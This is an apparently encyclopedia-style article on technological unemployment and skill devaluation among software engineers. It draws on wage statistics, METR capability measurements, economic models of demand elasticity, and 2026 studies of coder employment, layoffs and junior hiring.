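# Technological Unemployment and Skill Devaluation among Software Engineers

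## Technological unemployment and skill devaluation defined

Technological unemployment is unemployment caused by technology that reduces the labour a kind of work requires. Skill devaluation is a fall in what the market pays for a skill, or in the number of jobs that require it, while the worker's ability stays the same. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A programmer can keep a job but earn less, or lose a job in a recession even though the skill is worth as much as before.

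AI coding tools have made both ideas relevant to software engineers. These tools use a language model (an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and code) to write, explain, test or repair programs. The occupation is an early test of what happens to people when a skill that takes years to learn and has paid well loses value. In May 2025, the average software developer in the United States earned $148,100 a year, compared with $69,770 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

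### Technological unemployment and other kinds of unemployment

Economists had argued about machines and jobs for more than a century before the British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment". In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) described it as a "new disease" that appears when ways of saving labour are "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". By this definition, an economy can save a great deal of labour every year without technological unemployment, provided that new work appears just as fast.

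Keynes thought technological unemployment was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", and predicted that living standards in the progressive countries would be four to eight times higher a century later. A maladjustment of fifteen years would be short on that scale, but it would take up more than a third of a forty-year working life, and a programmer who was 45 when it began would be 60 when it ended.

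Keynes published the essay at the start of the Great Depression. As Skidelsky (2012) points out in *Labour's Paradise Lost*, it separates technological unemployment from the unemployment that temporary economic breakdowns cause. Economists call the latter cyclical unemployment. It occurs when total spending falls and firms in many industries cut staff at once, and most of them hire again when spending recovers. A software company that lays off developers because its customers have stopped buying adds to cyclical unemployment. Frictional unemployment is the ordinary gap between jobs, as when a developer resigns in March, looks for work, and starts elsewhere in May.

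Structural unemployment lasts longer because job seekers lack the skills that hiring employers want or live in the wrong place. Technological unemployment is one form of it, but structural unemployment can have other causes. When a bank moves its programming jobs from Ohio to Poland, the Ohio programmers face structural unemployment even though no machine has replaced them.

These labels classify unemployment by cause, but the cause is often hard to identify in a particular case and can change over time. Suppose a company dismisses twenty developers in a downturn and then, when orders return, buys AI coding tools and rehires only eight. For the other twelve, unemployment that began as cyclical has become technological. Deciding whether someone's unemployment is technological requires judging whether they would have had work without the technology, which nobody can observe directly.

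### Skill devaluation, atrophy, deskilling and obsolescence

Skill devaluation is a fall in demand for skills that a worker still has. For example, a freelance developer who has built online payment pages for ten years might once have sold clients forty hours of work per page. Now a client drafts the page with an AI coding tool and buys only ten hours of her time to check it, although she is as skilled as ever. People easily confuse skill devaluation with three other things.

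Atrophy is a loss of ability through lack of use. A developer who has let an AI tool find every bug for two years may no longer be able to trace a fault through a large program on her own. An employer could detect this with a coding test, and she could probably reverse it with practice. Devaluation shows up in wages and vacancies rather than in test results, and practice will not reverse it.

Deskilling means redesigning a job so that people with less training can do it. An insurance company that once paid a developer to write its monthly sales reports might now pay a clerk less to describe each report to an AI tool and check the totals.

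Obsolescence means that the work itself disappears, rather than passing to someone who does it for a lower wage. Specialists once made a good living from Flash, a format for web animations and games. Adobe stopped supporting its Flash player at the end of 2020, browsers dropped it, and customers no longer had a reason to order Flash work.

Deskilling and obsolescence can both devalue a skill. So can a tool that lets each developer produce more, if demand for software does not rise correspondingly. Atrophy is the loss of a worker's ability rather than of the skill's market value, but it may follow devaluation if the worker leaves the trade and begins to forget it.

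### Why a specialised skill is a risky investment

Economists treat training as an investment. The student pays tuition and gives up several years of wages, expecting higher earnings for the rest of a career. For programmers, this investment is usually a bachelor's degree, which *Computer Programmers*, an entry in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational handbook, lists as the typical requirement for entry.

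The risk arises because students pay the full cost of a degree before they know how long it will raise their pay. If a skill adds P dollars a year to someone's pay for T years, and the interest rate is r, the extra pay is worth P × (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r on the day of graduation. Consider a hypothetical student whose degree costs $200,000 in fees and lost wages and who then earns $25,000 a year more than she would have without it. At an interest rate of 4 percent, forty years of that premium are worth about $495,000, far more than the degree cost. If the premium vanishes after ten years, it is worth about $203,000 and she roughly breaks even. If it vanishes after five, she loses about $89,000.

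Owners of other assets can protect themselves in ways that a software engineer cannot. A shareholder can sell shares in a company she has doubts about, and can spread her money across a hundred others. A worker cannot sell off a skill, and few people have the time to train for more than one or two occupations. Private insurance against a fall in pay is also hard to arrange. An insurer could not easily tell whether a customer's pay had fallen because of the market or because the customer had stopped trying. The people most worried about their occupation would be the most eager to buy, and a new technology would bring claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Public unemployment insurance replaces part of a lost wage for some months, but it does not make up the difference if the next job pays less.

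Some of this investment is less specialised than the rest. According to the Bureau's handbook entry, a computer science degree prepares students to learn new programming languages easily, and programmers have often stayed employed when one language declined by moving to another. Switching languages offers less protection against AI coding tools, which write code in all the common languages.

### AI coding tools in 2023 and in late 2026

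In 2023 the common AI coding tools did small pieces of work on request. GitHub Copilot, an assistant inside the code editor, suggested the rest of a line or a short function, which the developer accepted or rejected. ChatGPT answered questions, such as what an error message meant or how to sort a list in an unfamiliar programming language. The developer still decided what to build, combined the pieces, ran the program and found most of the bugs.

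By late 2026, developers hand whole tasks to AI agents. An agent receives a request in ordinary language, reads the project's files, writes the code, runs it, and revises it when a test fails. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents' progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The "50 percent time horizon" is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, a leading model of August 2025, a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its existing tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours,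 or two ordinary working days.

There is less evidence on long tasks than the rising curve suggests. A METR researcher's early 2026 essay, *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, reports how Claude Opus 4.6 performed on the test set's 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

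In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions, and METR judged that it probably could not carry out research projects of several weeks fully and reliably. By November, METR (2026) rated the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, "a substantial step above" an earlier model, Claude Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check. METR also published a broader update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

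AI has improved more slowly at work that depends on judgment. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

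As METR warns, a tool that can finish a day-long task cannot necessarily do a developer's job for a day. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the completion times it reports for humans are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. Still, writing correct code to a clear specification was a large part of what employers paid programmers for in 2023, and it is the part the tools now do best.

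### Whom the official statistics count

US statistics separate "computer programmers" from "software developers", although "programmer", "developer" and "software engineer" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech. In these statistics, programmers write and test code, largely from designs by other people. Developers work out what users need and design the software, and many also write the code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* places software engineers among the developers.

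The two categories differ enormously in size:

| Official category, May 2025 | Employees | Average annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 92,230 | $105,170 |
| Software developers | 1,687,890 | $148,100 |

These figures come from the Bureau's wage survey, which excludes the self-employed. There are about eighteen developers for every computer programmer, so a headline about disappearing "programmers" may concern only about 5 percent of the two groups combined. The number of programmers has also been falling for a long time. The Bureau's handbook entry, *Computer Programmers*, lists 121,200 jobs in 2024, including the self-employed, while an archived edition lists 363,100 in 2010. Most of those years passed before AI coding tools existed. Some of the decline may come from how jobs are labeled, since employers' job titles do not always match the official categories. O*NET OnLine's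 *Computer Programmers*, a page of the government's occupational database, lists "Java Developer" among the titles of computer programmers.

Occupation also differs from industry. Only 9 percent of software developers work for software publishers. Ten percent work in finance and insurance, 8 percent in manufacturing, and the largest group, 30 percent, in computer systems design and related services. Job cuts at a software company therefore include salespeople and recruiters, while a developer dismissed by a bank appears in the finance figures. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics added a classification by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already used for. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) presents this score, which does not measure job loss, as a way to compare occupations.

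Unemployment has a narrow official meaning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* sets out the rules of the monthly survey of about 60,000 households that produces the figures. Anyone who did any paid work in the survey week counts as employed. People count as unemployed if they have no job, could start one, and have actively looked for work in the previous four weeks (people waiting to be recalled from a layoff also qualify). Taking a training course does not count as looking. Everyone else is outside the labour force, including "discouraged workers", who want a job but have stopped looking because, for example, they believe there is none in their line of work.

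Hannah, a hypothetical graduate, finishes a computer science degree in May 2026. One company she applies to would have hired her three years earlier, but now gives a beginner's work to an AI agent. In June she has no job and is sending out applications, so under these rules she is unemployed. But the survey classes unemployed people by their last job, and hers was in a campus café, so it does not count her as an unemployed programmer.

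In September Hannah takes a full-time job in a clothes shop, so she is now counted as employed, as a retail worker. She still applies for programming jobs in the evenings, but survey interviewers do not ask employed people whether they are looking for other work. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is the employed plus the unemployed. Hannah is no longer unemployed but is still in the labour force, so her move to the shop slightly lowers the rate. Economists would call her underemployed. Lumen Learning's textbook page *How Economists Define and Compute Unemployment Rate* gives an almost identical example, a finance graduate who works as a sales clerk and is counted as employed.

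The Bureau's broader measures would not include her either. The widest one adds people who work part-time because they cannot get full-time hours, but Hannah works forty hours a week. She never lost a programming job, so she is absent from layoff figures and surveys of displaced workers. She has no unemployment claim on file because, as a newcomer to the labour market, she was not entitled to benefits. If she later leaves the shop to train full-time as an electrician and stops applying for jobs, she will no longer count as part of the labour force. Graduates worked in shops long before AI coding tools existed, so Hannah's case alone cannot show whether the tools kept her out of programming. To detect an effect on people like her, researchers have to compare hiring by age and experience with the hiring they would have expected without the tools.

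## Whether AI tools have reduced the number of programming jobs

When a tool helps each programmer produce more software, software gets cheaper and customers buy more of it. Employers then need fewer programmers if sales grow more slowly than output per programmer, and more if sales grow faster. In the United States, employment in jobs that involve writing code has kept growing since 2022, but more slowly than before. AI coding tools are one of several possible reasons for the slowdown.

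### When higher productivity cuts jobs

The price elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Let A be output per worker relative to its level before the new tool. If competition forces software firms to pass the whole saving on to customers, the price falls to 1/A of its old level. If e is constant, customers then buy A^e times as much software as before. Since each worker produces A times as much, employers need A^e / A, or A^(e−1), times as many workers as before.

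If AI tools raise output per worker by 50 percent, A is 1.5 and the price falls by a third. The effect on jobs then depends entirely on e:

| Price elasticity (e) | Software sold | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% more | 18% fewer |
| 1 | 50% more | no change |
| 1.5 | 84% more | 22% more |

The assumption about prices matters a great deal. If firms keep the saving as profit instead of cutting prices, customers buy no more than before, and a third of the jobs disappear. Prices may also fall by less than a third because programmers' pay is only part of the cost of software. If it is half, with the rest going on servers, sales staff and offices, a 50 percent productivity gain lowers the price by only a sixth. Even with e at 1.5, employment then falls by about 12 percent, and it rises only if e exceeds 2.2.

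The formula also holds everything else constant. Demand for software can grow because customers become richer or someone invents a new use for it, and employment can then rise even if e is below 1.

### Developer employment since 2022

Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, argues that demand for software has been elastic for decades. In February 2026 the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The wage survey's figure of 1.69 million is lower partly because it leaves out the self-employed. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, found that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, so population growth does not explain the rise.

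Bessen measures productivity by dividing the inflation-adjusted output of US software by the number of developers. Productivity grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Software output grew faster still, at about 9.3 percent a year, so employers needed more developers even though each unit of software took less work. These figures fit elastic demand but do not measure the elasticity, because companies might have bought more software even if prices had not fallen. Bessen calls the three years of faster productivity growth "only suggestive".

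Demand can also stop being elastic. During the nineteenth century, machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth. As Bessen recounts, cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it, and textile employment grew for over a century. By the mid-twentieth century, people already had plenty of clothes, so lower prices no longer led them to buy much more, and textile employment stopped growing. In the formula's terms, e had fallen from above 1 to below 1. Bessen does not expect this to happen to software soon, because people still want new products and developers still have to design and check them.

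*AI and Coder Employment*, by Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026), estimates how many people would be writing code if AI tools had not arrived. It defines coders as people in occupations that use programming heavily, including developers, programmers, database administrators and some scientists. There were about 5.7 million of them in November 2022.

A simple comparison of growth before and after ChatGPT could mislead, because the industries that employ the most coders might have slowed down for other reasons. Crane and Soto therefore calculate a counterfactual, the growth that coder employment would have had if coders had kept pace with the other staff in their industries:

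counterfactual growth = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here s is the share of all coders who work in an industry, and g is the growth rate of that industry's employment, excluding coders. Suppose 60 percent of coders work for software contractors, whose other staff grows by 5 percent in a year, and 40 percent work for banks, whose other staff grows by 1 percent. The counterfactual growth rate is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4 percent. If coder employment grows by only 1 percent, something that affected coders in particular accounts for the 2.4-point difference.

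Coder employment grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1 percent a year afterwards. Slower growth in the industries that employ coders explains part of the change. After accounting for this, coder employment still grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before. Crane and Soto ran the same test on the fifth of jobs least exposed to AI and found no consistent slowdown.

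Over three years, the shortfall comes to roughly 500,000 jobs. Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated that many jobs from the economy, since most of the people who would have filled them probably found other work. The estimate also depends somewhat on which workers they count as coders. When they made that group a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the results lost statistical significance, although nearly all still pointed to a slowdown.

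These findings are compatible with Bessen's, because an occupation can grow and still fall short of its earlier path. An occupation of one million people that grows 1 percent a year gains about 30,000 jobs in three years, but has about 124,000 fewer than if it had kept growing at its earlier rate of 4.9 percent. The two studies also cover different groups of workers. Developers were only about 37 percent of Crane and Soto's coders in 2022, so the number of developers could rise quickly while the whole group grew slowly.

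Both papers appeared in March 2026, and AI coding tools have improved considerably since then. Two more recent reports on vacancies give a mixed picture, but neither shows a collapse. In October, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported a 15 percent rise in US software listings, led by senior and AI-related roles. A month later, Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026) found that demand for engineers had stalled, based on job openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide.

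### Whether more code means more software

AI tools have increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software, which is the A in the formula. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, and compared the two for 30 weeks.

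Together, the tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 percent, but the number of projects rose by only 50 percent and the number of releases (packaged versions that users can install) by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. When this work takes as long as before, faster coding mostly increases the number of changes waiting for it.

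The predicted effect on jobs depends considerably on how output per worker is measured. With e at 0.5, a 180 percent rise in output per worker would eliminate 40 percent of jobs, but a 30 percent rise would eliminate only 12 percent. With e at 1.5, the 180 percent rise would increase jobs by 67 percent and the 30 percent rise would increase them by 14 percent.

Demirer and colleagues also examined whether people were using more software. More new apps appeared in four large online marketplaces from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the marketplaces. Demand for consumer apps may therefore be less elastic than Bessen's figures for all software suggest. The study does not cover software that companies buy or build for their own use, which a large share of developers work on.

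*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined one such employer, a company that makes customer-support software for other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output of pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. The study used records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

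The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Their cautious estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The true figure could be as high as 2.09, because the comparison cannot detect improvements that reached everyone at once.

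The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while AI reviewers came to cover 84 percent. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, although some defects take longer to appear than the study lasted.

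Few other companies are likely to do as well. This one placed no limit on spending on AI tools, and much of its code was new. In its older projects the gain was only about 12 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. The company also did not reduce the number of people writing code as productivity rose. Total pull requests tripled while output per developer doubled, which implies that the number of people submitting code grew by about half, although some may have been managers returning to programming.

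### Layoffs attributed to AI

Companies often blame AI when they announce layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71 percent from October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). They attributed 20,992 of these to AI, bringing the number of cuts attributed to AI that year to 142,393, or 21 percent of the year's total, as the Chinese financial site CFi.CN reported in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

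These totals cover every occupation, so they are weak evidence about programmers. The employers that cited AI for job cuts in November included insurers and makers of consumer products, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Announced cuts for all reasons were 41 percent lower in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025.

Employers also have a motive to exaggerate the role of AI. Investors may see a company as modern if it replaces staff with AI, but as badly run if it hired too many people. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) cite a survey in which 59 percent of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial problems. They examined several well-known cases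 and found other explanations for each.

Block, a payments company, announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, and its founder Jack Dorsey said that AI allowed smaller teams. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. In April, Snap laid off about 1,000 people, and its chief executive cited AI, which he said was writing 65 percent of the company's new code. But an activist investor had been demanding lower costs, and about 150 of the jobs were in Snap's augmented-reality division. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI had been replacing programmers, the cuts would have fallen on programming jobs throughout the company.

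Since March 2025, the form that large employers use to report mass layoffs to New York State has included a box for technological innovation or automation. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so. It laid off 46 of the about 25,000 people whom employers had laid off in the state. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some companies may have had reasons to leave the box blank.

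Narayanan and Kapoor have stronger evidence that employers use AI as an excuse than that AI has eliminated few jobs. They cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21 percent said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2 percent because of AI already in use. They take this as a sign that executives believe the hype. But a programmer dismissed because her company expects AI to do her work has still lost her job because of AI. They also note that employers respond to AI mainly by hiring more slowly, which layoff notices do not show.

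The cuts at Oracle and Meta are harder to attribute to causes other than AI. Channel Dive reported that Oracle cut 21,000 employees and cited "the adoption and deployment of AI technologies". Meta eliminated 8,000 jobs, and the cuts fell most heavily on managers and software engineers. Meta's layoffs fit the pattern expected from replacement by AI better than Snap's do, but Meta was also investing billions of dollars in AI and may have cut jobs to help pay for it.

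Hiring at large technology companies fell less for engineers than for other jobs. Engineers made up 55 percent of hiring at the largest of these companies, up from 46 percent in 2019, according to figures from the investment firm SignalFire that Channel Dive cites. Technology companies as a whole were hiring at 75 percent of their pre-pandemic rate.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give a reason to expect few AI layoffs. They divide software work into deciding what to build, designing and writing the program, and delivering a product that someone has checked and will answer for. AI tools have greatly shortened the second stage, but in the studies Narayanan and Kapoor cite, developers spent only 9 to 61 percent of their time coding even before these tools existed. They argue that as AI takes over simple decisions, companies will compete on harder ones, and that customers and courts will still want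 a person to be responsible when software fails.

This argument limits how much AI can raise productivity, but it does not rule out job losses. Suppose coding takes 40 percent of a developer's time and AI reduces that to nothing. The developer can then finish the same work in 60 percent of the time, so output per worker rises by 67 percent. If e is 0.5, employment falls by 23 percent even though only the coding stage has changed. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this conclusion because they expect demand for software to be highly elastic, especially inside companies, where software can take over work that people now do by hand.

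Checking code may also require fewer people than expected. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI took over much of the code review within months, and nearly a third of changes went ahead without any human review.

### Other causes of the slump after 2022

Software hiring began to fall before AI tools could plausibly have caused it. The software engineer Pallas (2026) points out in *Good Night, and Good Luck* that job postings peaked before ChatGPT existed. Crane and Soto note that openings for developers on the job site Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, when AI tools still wrote only short pieces of code.

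The end of the pandemic boom better explains those two years. People spent more online while they stayed at home, and technology companies hired quickly to keep up. Employment at US software publishers grew by more than 10 percent a year between early 2020 and October 2022, then stopped growing. By mid-2025, employment across the industries that use the most coders was about what Crane and Soto would have expected from those industries' growth before the pandemic, which is consistent with a correction after over-hiring.

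Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which made it more expensive to pay developers now for products that would earn money years later. Young companies that depended on investors had the most to lose.

A change in tax law made developers more expensive in the same year. US companies had been able to deduct research spending, which usually includes developers' salaries, from their taxable income immediately, but from 2022 they had to spread the deduction over five years. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers would previously have had no taxable profit. Under the new rule it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, because the rule treated the spending as starting halfway through the year. At a tax rate of 21 percent, it owed $189,000 despite having no cash profit. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025.

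The evidence on how much the tax change mattered is inconsistent. Of two studies that Crane and Soto cite, one found that companies cut research spending and the other found no reduction in research within firms. Crane and Soto also found that coder employment fell behind the counterfactual by a similar amount in industries where fewer than a tenth of workers are coders. Those industries do less software research, so the tax change should have affected them less.

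Over-hiring and interest rates probably account for most of the fall in vacancies in 2022 and 2023. They explain less well why coder employment then fell behind employment in other occupations in the same industries. The counterfactual assumes that a downturn affects all of an industry's occupations equally, which could be wrong if companies had over-hired coders more than accountants or salespeople. But coder employment in late 2022 was close to its pre-pandemic trend, which suggests that companies did not have a large surplus of coders to cut.

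The timing also gives some support to the view that AI has reduced programming jobs. Crane and Soto found that the gap between coders and the counterfactual widened mainly from the middle of 2024, well after interest rates had risen and the first wave of technology layoffs had passed. Their formal test for sudden changes, however, found a break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. They suspect that the test picked up the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI, and their monthly data are too noisy to settle the question.

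### Employers with and without AI in Denmark

Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom affected employers whether or not they used AI, so comparing employers that adopted AI with others in the same economy can remove much of the influence of these factors. Humlum and Vestergaard made this comparison in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) using data from Denmark, where hiring and firing are about as easy as in the United States. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations with high AI exposure, including software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

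Two years after ChatGPT's release, AI chatbots had almost no average effect on the earnings or hours of workers who used them, compared with similar workers who did not. The data ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent, and there was no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations studied. Most chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks.

The paper updates *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, which the same researchers released in 2025. The new version adds evidence that chatbot users were more likely to move into better-paid occupations, though too few did so to raise average earnings.

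The records end in December 2024, so the results provide little evidence about today's coding agents. The method would also not detect harm that AI did to both adopters and non-adopters. For example, if AI made software cheaper everywhere, a company that avoided the tools might lose customers and cut its staff too.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment fell in Danish occupations with high AI exposure, as a Stanford study of payroll records had found in the United States. But the Danish decline was no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI chatbots than at those that did not.

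## Reduced hiring of junior programmers

An employer that needs less programming work can shrink its staff without dismissing anyone by not replacing some of the programmers who leave each year. This hurts the people it would otherwise have hired, many of them at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of payroll data, shows that US employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations with high AI exposure has fallen since 2022. The same pattern appeared in Denmark, but the study's figures cannot establish its cause. The strongest evidence that AI coding tools reduce junior hiring comes from *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), a study of large companies that adopted GitHub Copilot.

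### Why employers hire less instead of dismissing staff

A company with 100 programmers might lose 15 in a normal year and hire 15 replacements. If AI coding tools allow 90 people to do the same work, the company can shrink to that size without layoffs by hiring five people that year instead of 15. Its hiring falls by two thirds and its staff by a tenth.

Companies have good reasons to shrink by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing staff. Dismissals damage goodwill and involve severance pay, and the people who leave take their knowledge of the company's own programs with them. The company also cannot recover what it spent on recruiting and training them. Economists call labour "quasi-fixed" when such costs discourage employers from adjusting staff numbers to every change in their needs. A cut in hiring is also easier to reverse if the AI tools turn out worse than managers expected.

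Layoff counts leave out people who were never hired, such as Hannah, the hypothetical graduate who ended up in a clothes shop. Even a company that rejects someone like her may not know whether it would have hired her without AI, so researchers can only estimate the number of missing hires.

Programmers who keep their jobs may also be worse off because, as Raymond and Dillon point out, fewer openings elsewhere make it harder for them to move to a better job or bargain for higher pay.

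### How researchers score AI exposure

Most studies of young workers compare occupations with high and low AI exposure. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2024) provides a widely used set of exposure scores, based on the tasks that the government database O*NET lists for each occupation. Human raters and GPT-4 classified each task by whether a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality of the work.

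In the version Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, a task counts fully if a language model could achieve this on its own, and half if the model would need extra software built around it. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which four count fully, four count half and two do not count, its score is (4 + 4 × 0.5) / 10, or 0.6.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide occupations into five groups by exposure score. Software developers and computer programmers are in the most exposed fifth, with accountants and customer service representatives. Plumbers are in the least exposed fifth, and electricians and welders are in the second least exposed.

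The scores don't account for how much more software customers would buy if it became cheaper, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) acknowledges. They also rate what AI could do, not what people use it for, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues add the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with the AI model Claude by occupational task and type of use. For example, the index counts a programmer asking Claude to repair a faulty script as automation, and a programmer asking it to check the logic of a database query she wrote as augmentation.

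A fixed AI-exposure score can also go out of date as employers change what a job involves. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to extract and rate the tasks in 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. Average exposure fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, about 52 percent of the decline came from employers advertising fewer of the exposed jobs, and another 39 percent came from changes in the tasks within similar jobs. A junior developer's job in 2025 may therefore contain less work that AI can do than a job with the same title in 2021.

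### Young workers in payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Payroll records show whom a firm paid, so they do not depend on workers updating an online profile. About 30 percent of the records lacked a job title, and the researchers filled many of these gaps using the same worker's records from other months.

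They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations with workers of the same age in the other three. Setting employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, at 100 gives:

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths of occupations | 100 | 89 |
| Three less exposed fifths | 100 | 110 |

If employment in the exposed group had kept pace with the other group, it would have reached 110. It reached 89, about 19 percent lower. The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025.

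Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the total. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

The gap between young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI opened because their hiring rates diverged. Separation rates have fallen for both groups since 2022, and by at least as much in the most exposed jobs. If employers had been dismissing young staff and replacing them with AI, separations in exposed jobs should have risen.

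The decline continued in June 2026, when employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 4.3 percent lower than a year earlier, according to ADP Research, the research arm of the payroll company ADP. It was the 33rd month in a row with a year-on-year fall.

The 19 percent figure covers programmers together with receptionists, bookkeepers and many others. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll results monthly, tracks software developers separately. It shows a large decline in employment among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups, and growth among older developers.

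In the 2021–2026 sample, employment of young workers grew 19.3 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Without computer occupations, the difference was 19.0 points. A slump confined to technology jobs therefore cannot explain the overall pattern, although it could explain part of what happened to young developers.

The way people use AI provides some evidence that it has reduced the employment of young workers. Their employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use Claude to automate tasks, while using Claude to augment work was not linked to a similar decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, learned from courses and manuals, more easily than tacit knowledge, gained through practice. For example, a new graduate may know how to write a standard sorting function, while a colleague with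 ten years at the company knows which old program will fail if someone changes it. The researchers do not treat this explanation as proven.

### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and report several results that weaken the case that AI caused the fall in young workers' employment. Employment trends in exposed occupations already differed from those in other occupations before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and from mid-2020 it fell by about 30 points. About 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, but the other 17 took the group below its relative position in 2018 and 2019, which a return to normal cannot explain.

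Education makes a larger difference. In a sample of firms observed since 2018, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 18 points, but it shrank to 9 when the researchers controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation. In the sample that begins in 2021, the same adjustment reduced the gap from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

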